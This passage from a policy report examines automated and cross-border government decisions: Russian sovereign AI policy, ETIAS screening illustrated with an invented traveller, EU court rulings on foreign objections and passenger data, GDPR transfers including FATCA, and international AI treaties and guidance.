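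He has also been open about the economic motive. When large companies object that free open models are sometimes better than Russian ones, he replies that Russian developers need demand and income to improve. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in October that the transition period should help create long-term demand for domestic AI services (the news agency Prime's *Правительство определит сферы применения суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026)). This is a familiar argument for protecting a young industry, but industrial policy calls for different rules than security does. A state concerned only about security could accept Qwen on its own closed servers, while one that wants to support its developers has to exclude Qwen or require a Russian company to rework it.

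Protecting domestic developers can also make public bodies dependent on them. Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a law firm's note on competition risks, points out that entering this market already takes enormous investment. State support and reserved fields could make a few developers dominant. A ministry with two approved suppliers may find it harder to replace one of them than to replace a foreign company that has ten competitors. The Gaidar Institute adds that the undefined test of values gives officials wide latitude and creates a risk of corruption.

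### Whether sovereign control helps the citizen

The most serious objection is that sovereign control protects a state from other states, while the people in this report mostly needed protection from their own. Australia could inspect, change and stop Robodebt at any time, yet it ran the scheme for four years. The Dutch state controlled SyRI and used that control to keep the model secret from the court. Choosing a domestic supplier over a foreign one would not have prevented or fixed either scheme.

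State control can even leave citizens worse off. If all data must stay in the country, the domestic police can obtain them more easily. A test for traditional values lets the government influence what the model writes about families or religion, including in letters to citizens. Klerk.ru notes that Russia's act gives no right to a decision by a person and does not divide liability. The legal scholar Elena Butaeva, writing in Российская газета, regrets that the final version omits the users of AI. She accepts that authorities may use AI to monitor and process large amounts of data, but asks what officials are for if AI prepares their decisions.

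Still, some of the citizen's rights depend on the authority's control of the system. The Houston school district could not explain its teachers' scores because the supplier would not share the method, and an office whose model has disappeared from a foreign cloud cannot show a court what the model did. An authority that holds the model can at least be ordered to open it to inspection. The useful part of sovereign control for Ms Lind is a stored copy of the version that drafted her refusal, but she also needs a court that can make the office run her file through it again.

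## Decisions that rely on another country's data or systems

A court can order Ms Lind's housing office to open its records because the office, the population register and the court are all in the same country. Officials who decide about foreigners, taxpayers and suspects often rely on a match, an alert or an objection from another state. The official who signs the decision usually cannot see the file on which that information is based, and her country's courts have no power over the authority that keeps the file.

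Such alerts can come from the Schengen Information System, a database in which European states list people they want to arrest or keep out. It can compare fingerprints to confirm who someone is, and a state may then refuse that person a visa or detain them. Hubková (2024), in *EU administrative decision-making delegated to machines*, calls this semi-automated because an official takes the final decision, but notes that a system's result can form the core of that decision.

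The Court of Justice of the EU limited this kind of reliance in 2006. Spain had refused to admit two Algerian men married to Spanish citizens solely because another state had entered alerts about them. The Court held that Spain should first have checked whether the men posed a genuine and serious threat, if necessary by asking the other state for background information. However, as family members of EU citizens, the men had stronger rights under EU law than most travellers.

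### One traveller's application under ETIAS

ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, will screen visitors who do not need a visa, such as Britons, Americans and Brazilians. The EU adopted the regulation in 2018 and planned to launch the system in 2021, then in the last quarter of 2026. In August 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). Corry's *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (2026) attributes the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, the biometric register that has replaced passport stamps.

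By 19 October the European Commission had not named a launch date for ETIAS, and it has promised to announce one several months in advance, according to UNIAN's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026). ETIAS will be voluntary for at least its first six months, so even if it launched in January 2027, it would not be compulsory before July.

Suppose ETIAS is running in 2029, and Ana Duarte, an invented Brazilian nurse, wants to visit her sister in Lisbon. In 2027 she had a holiday in Italy and flew home on time, but border staff had suspended the Entry/Exit System that day to shorten a queue, so it has no record of her leaving. Authorities are already allowed to suspend it for this reason, according to UA.News' *ABTA urges Britons not to apply for ETIAS before launch*. In 2028 Austrian border guards turned her away in Vienna because the system listed her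 as having overstayed.

She fills in an online form and pays €20. The form asks about her passport, address, education, job and first destination, and about serious convictions, stays in war zones and past orders to leave a country. Software compares her answers with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime, and with screening rules. These rules look for combinations of characteristics such as age, nationality, education and occupation that the authorities associate with risks like overstaying.

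If nothing matches, the software issues the authorisation, which lasts for up to three years. Under the ETIAS Regulation, only an official can refuse an application, although Marchetti (2026), in *European Union*, describes the system as automatically denying authorisation.

The software finds two matches for Ms Duarte: the Italian stay with no recorded exit and the refusal in Vienna. Staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, then have up to 12 hours to check whether the records are hers. This check helps travellers who share a name with someone on a list, but not Ms Duarte, because the records are hers and one of them is wrong.

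Ms Duarte's file then goes to a national unit for manual examination. This is generally the unit of the state that supplied the matching data or, if several states supplied data, the state that supplied the most recent. Austria therefore handles her application, although she wants to go to Portugal. The official must refuse anyone with an entry ban in the Schengen Information System. For a past overstay, the official has to assess the risk in the individual case, and may never refuse automatically because of a match with the screening rules. The official can ask for documents, and Ms Duarte sends the boarding pass from her flight home.

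The official also has to consult Italy, which has 60 hours to reply. No reply counts as agreement, but if Italy gives a reasoned negative opinion, Austria must refuse, even if the Austrian official is convinced that the boarding pass is genuine. An official did assess Ms Duarte's case, but that official works in Italy, while Austria issues the refusal.

The refusal notice names the Austrian unit, gives a ground such as "illegal immigration risk" and explains how to appeal. Ms Duarte must appeal in Austria, under Austrian law. She can also apply again, because one refusal may not automatically lead to another, but the same records would produce the same matches, so it would be better to have the Entry/Exit System corrected first. She can request the correction in any participating state. Portugal could meanwhile give her an authorisation for its own territory only, for example on humanitarian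 grounds if her sister were seriously ill.

### Which court reviews a foreign objection

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in visa cases in *R.N.N.S.* (C-225/19), decided in November 2020. R.N.N.S., an Egyptian, wanted to visit the parents of his Dutch wife. In a second case, K.A., a Syrian living in Saudi Arabia, wanted to see her children in the Netherlands. The Dutch authorities refused both visas because another state regarded each applicant as a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. The standard form did not specify which of these grounds applied or which state had objected. Hungary had objected to his application and Germany to hers.

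The Court held that people cannot use their right to an effective remedy if they do not know whom or what to challenge. A state that refuses a visa because another state objected must name the objecting state and the specific ground for refusal, with the essence of the reasons where appropriate. It must also name the authority that can explain how to appeal in the objecting state.

The Court then divided the review between the two countries.

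| Question | Who reviews it |
|---|---|
| Did the objection concern this applicant, and not a namesake? | A court in the refusing state |
| Did the authorities follow the consultation procedure? | A court in the refusing state |
| Does the decision name the objecting state and the ground? | A court in the refusing state |
| Was the objection justified? | A court in the objecting state |

This division makes sense because a Dutch judge cannot order a Hungarian ministry to produce its evidence. But the division can require an applicant to bring two cases in two languages from a third country, and successfully challenging the objection does not in itself give her a visa. If the objection rests on secret intelligence, the "essence" of the reasons she receives may be a single sentence.

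No ETIAS refusal has yet come before a court. The reasoning in *R.N.N.S.* rests on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, so it should apply to Italy's negative opinion too. Ms Duarte would then learn that Italy had objected, and an Italian court could examine whether she overstayed.

EU law already lets people go to court in any member state to have an alert about them in the Schengen Information System corrected or deleted, and the other states must enforce the final judgment. Extending this arrangement to objections would spare applicants the second case, although states would probably resist letting foreign judges assess their security concerns.

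### Passenger data and the review of each match

Airlines hold a passenger name record for each booking, including the itinerary, contact information and means of payment. The EU had negotiated an agreement to pass these records to Canada, where the authorities would screen them automatically for links to terrorism and serious transnational crime. In July 2017, the Court of Justice found in Opinion 1/15 that the EU could not conclude the agreement in that form.

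The Court required Canada's preset screening criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, so that they pick out people under reasonable suspicion. The databases used for comparison had to be reliable and up to date. A person also had to re-examine each match individually, without automated means, before the authorities took any measure against the passenger. EU judges could make these safeguards a condition of sending the data, although they cannot supervise Canadian border officials.

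The June 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) dealt with the EU's own directive on passenger data. The Court based its ban on self-learning systems on the directive's wording, which refers to criteria determined in advance. It was also concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had produced a match, which would leave the passenger without an effective remedy.

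The criteria must take account of circumstances that count for the passenger as well as against her. When staff review a match and disagree with the system, their conclusion takes priority. A passenger who goes to court must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work. The judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

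The judgment also reports that individual review in 2018 and 2019 found at least five out of six matches to be wrong, whereas Polish job-centre clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. Reviewers seem to do much better when they expect most results to be wrong and have a specific match to check. The five-in-six figure does not include any wrong matches that reviewers missed.

ETIAS also combines preset rules with individual review. Marchetti notes that the AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it assesses the risk posed by a person who wants to enter the EU. But the act does not cover fixed-rule programs, so its oversight duties may not apply to a screening system simple enough to satisfy the Court. Even where the act applies, its original text did not require AI components of the EU's large border databases to comply until the end of 2030.

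### Personal data sent outside the EU

Chapter V of the GDPR sets out three ways to transfer personal data to countries outside the EU, in order of preference. The first is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without one, the sender needs appropriate safeguards, such as standard contractual clauses or a binding agreement between public authorities. If neither is in place, Article 49 allows transfers in specific situations, including for important reasons of public interest.

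The Court of Justice has struck down the first two adequacy arrangements for the United States, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in July 2020. It rejected Privacy Shield in *Schrems II* (C-311/18), mainly because American intelligence agencies could collect Europeans' data beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no independent body with binding powers to complain to. The Court let senders go on using standard clauses, but only if they check that the other country's law does not undermine the clauses. A town housing office that uses an American drafting service could hardly assess American surveillance law.

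The EU-US Data Privacy Framework of July 2023 spares it that task if the supplier has joined. In adopting the framework, the Commission relied on an American executive order that limits surveillance and creates a Data Protection Review Court. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, arguing that the review court was not independent. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice that October.

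The General Court assessed the framework as it stood in July 2023. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog that helps to monitor the safeguards, leaving it without a quorum. The judgment therefore did not settle whether the protection was still adequate after the dismissals.

An adequacy decision makes a transfer lawful, but it does not stop American investigators from demanding the files under the CLOUD Act. The transfer rules also do not ensure that data coming into the EU are correct, so an official who relies on a foreign record still has to check it as far as she can.

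### Automatic exchange of tax data

Tax authorities exchange data on a large scale because they cannot ask about a foreign account they do not know exists. According to the Council of the EU, member states automatically exchange data on bank accounts, income from digital platforms and other categories. *Council of the EU Updates Tax Info Agreements With 5 Countries* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reports that the EU has similar agreements on financial accounts with Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Andorra, San Marino and Monaco. A taxpayer can usually challenge a wrong record with her own bank statements, which makes these cases easier than Ms Duarte's.

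The dispute concerns FATCA, a 2010 American law that makes banks around the world report accounts held by American citizens. Luc Peeters, a hypothetical Belgian, was born in Boston while his parents studied there and left as a baby. He is still an American citizen, so his bank in Ghent reports his balance and interest each year to the Belgian finance ministry. The ministry forwards them to the American tax authority under an agreement between the two countries. The Data Privacy Framework does not cover this transfer, because it applies only to companies.

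Belgium's data protection authority prohibited these transfers in 2023, but the Market Court, a Brussels appeal court, annulled the decision and sent the case back. In April 2025 the authority again found the transfers unlawful. According to Realtid's *Spanien vill luckra upp GDPR*, the authority objected that the transfers lacked a legal basis and an impact assessment, that no one had informed the people concerned, and that the United States did not supply equivalent data in return. It gave the ministry a year to fix or stop the transfers.

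The ministry appealed, and the Market Court referred 13 questions to the Court of Justice. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025) summarises them. Some concern Article 96 of the GDPR, under which older international agreements remain in force if they complied with the EU law that applied before 24 May 2016. The Market Court asks who must prove this compliance and whether this transitional rule may last indefinitely. It also asks whether the transfers can rely on safeguards or on the public-interest exception in Article 49.

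The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, holds that Article 49 of the GDPR cannot justify large-scale, systematic transfers. Governments can reply that the GDPR's recitals include exchanges between tax administrations as an example of the public interest. That example supports sending data for a particular investigation more clearly than sending every customer's balance each year.

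Several governments want the law to settle the matter. In the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Germany wrote that the GDPR must allow automatic exchange with countries outside the EU, and that it was open to a specific solution in tax law. Spain proposed amending Article 49 of the GDPR in April 2026. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, replied in a note of 11 June that the issue did not belong in the Digital Omnibus, according to the Council of the EU.

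Later that month the issue was in the text after all, in a new recital, 40b. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the recital accepts tax cooperation agreements as a ground of public interest even for periodic and automated exchanges. In late September Spain also proposed a separate article in the EU's directive on tax cooperation, according to Realtid. On 26 October the leader of a group representing "accidental" Americans like Mr Peeters asked the European Data Protection Board to confirm that its limits on tax data exchanges still applied, according to Pinner's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* (2026). The request suggests that the recital, or something like it, was still in the text.

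A recital cannot override an article, so the Court could still find the transfers unlawful. Germany's suggestion of a specific tax rule seems better, because legislators could then attach safeguards, such as telling people which of their data has been sent abroad and limiting reports to accounts that matter for tax. Aura Salla, the lawmaker in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, is aiming for a committee vote before February 2027.

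### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI meant to bind the states that ratify it. It covers public authorities and companies that act for them. Each state chooses how to address risks from other private use.

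The convention requires states to ensure that authorities document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights and give people enough information to contest decisions that the systems made or substantially informed. People must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. States must also assess risks before and during use, provide for oversight and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights.

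The convention does not reserve any decision to an official, but its phrase "substantially informed" is useful because it covers decisions that an official signed after relying on a system. The convention might not help Ms Duarte, since its definition of AI probably does not cover a simple comparison of two database records. States also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, which could exclude some refusals at the border.

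The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By late 2025 the signatories included the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine, but no signatory had ratified it, so it was not in force. The Council of Europe's treaty office publishes a current list of signatures and ratifications.

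Even in force, the convention would have no court of its own. The parties would meet to discuss how they apply it and would report on what they have done. People in Council of Europe states can already go to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting their national remedies, but they have to rely on the older European Convention on Human Rights. The claimants against the Dutch fraud system SyRI relied on that older convention in their case in The Hague.

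### UNESCO and OECD guidance

UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of all 193 member states. Under the recommendation, people may choose to rely on AI but must remain responsible for that choice. As a rule, they should not hand life and death decisions to AI systems. States should always be able to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and should not give AI systems legal personality.

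The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 that call for people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge its output. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire systems that risk causing undue harm.

Officials in countries without an AI law can use this kind of guidance when they write procurement rules or design an impact assessment. It can also supply the wording of later laws. The EU's AI Act and the Framework Convention both define an AI system in terms close to the OECD's, so the OECD's non-binding guidance has influenced which systems these binding rules cover.

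The guidance does not give Ms Duarte a right to a decision, a deadline or a remedy, and neither organisation can fine a government that ignores it. A judge may cite the guidance when interpreting an unclear statute, but cannot annul a refusal just because the refusal conflicts with an ethical principle. Albania belongs to UNESCO, but the recommendation did not prevent its government from presenting a chatbot as a minister. The government could argue that it complied, since the president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for the system.
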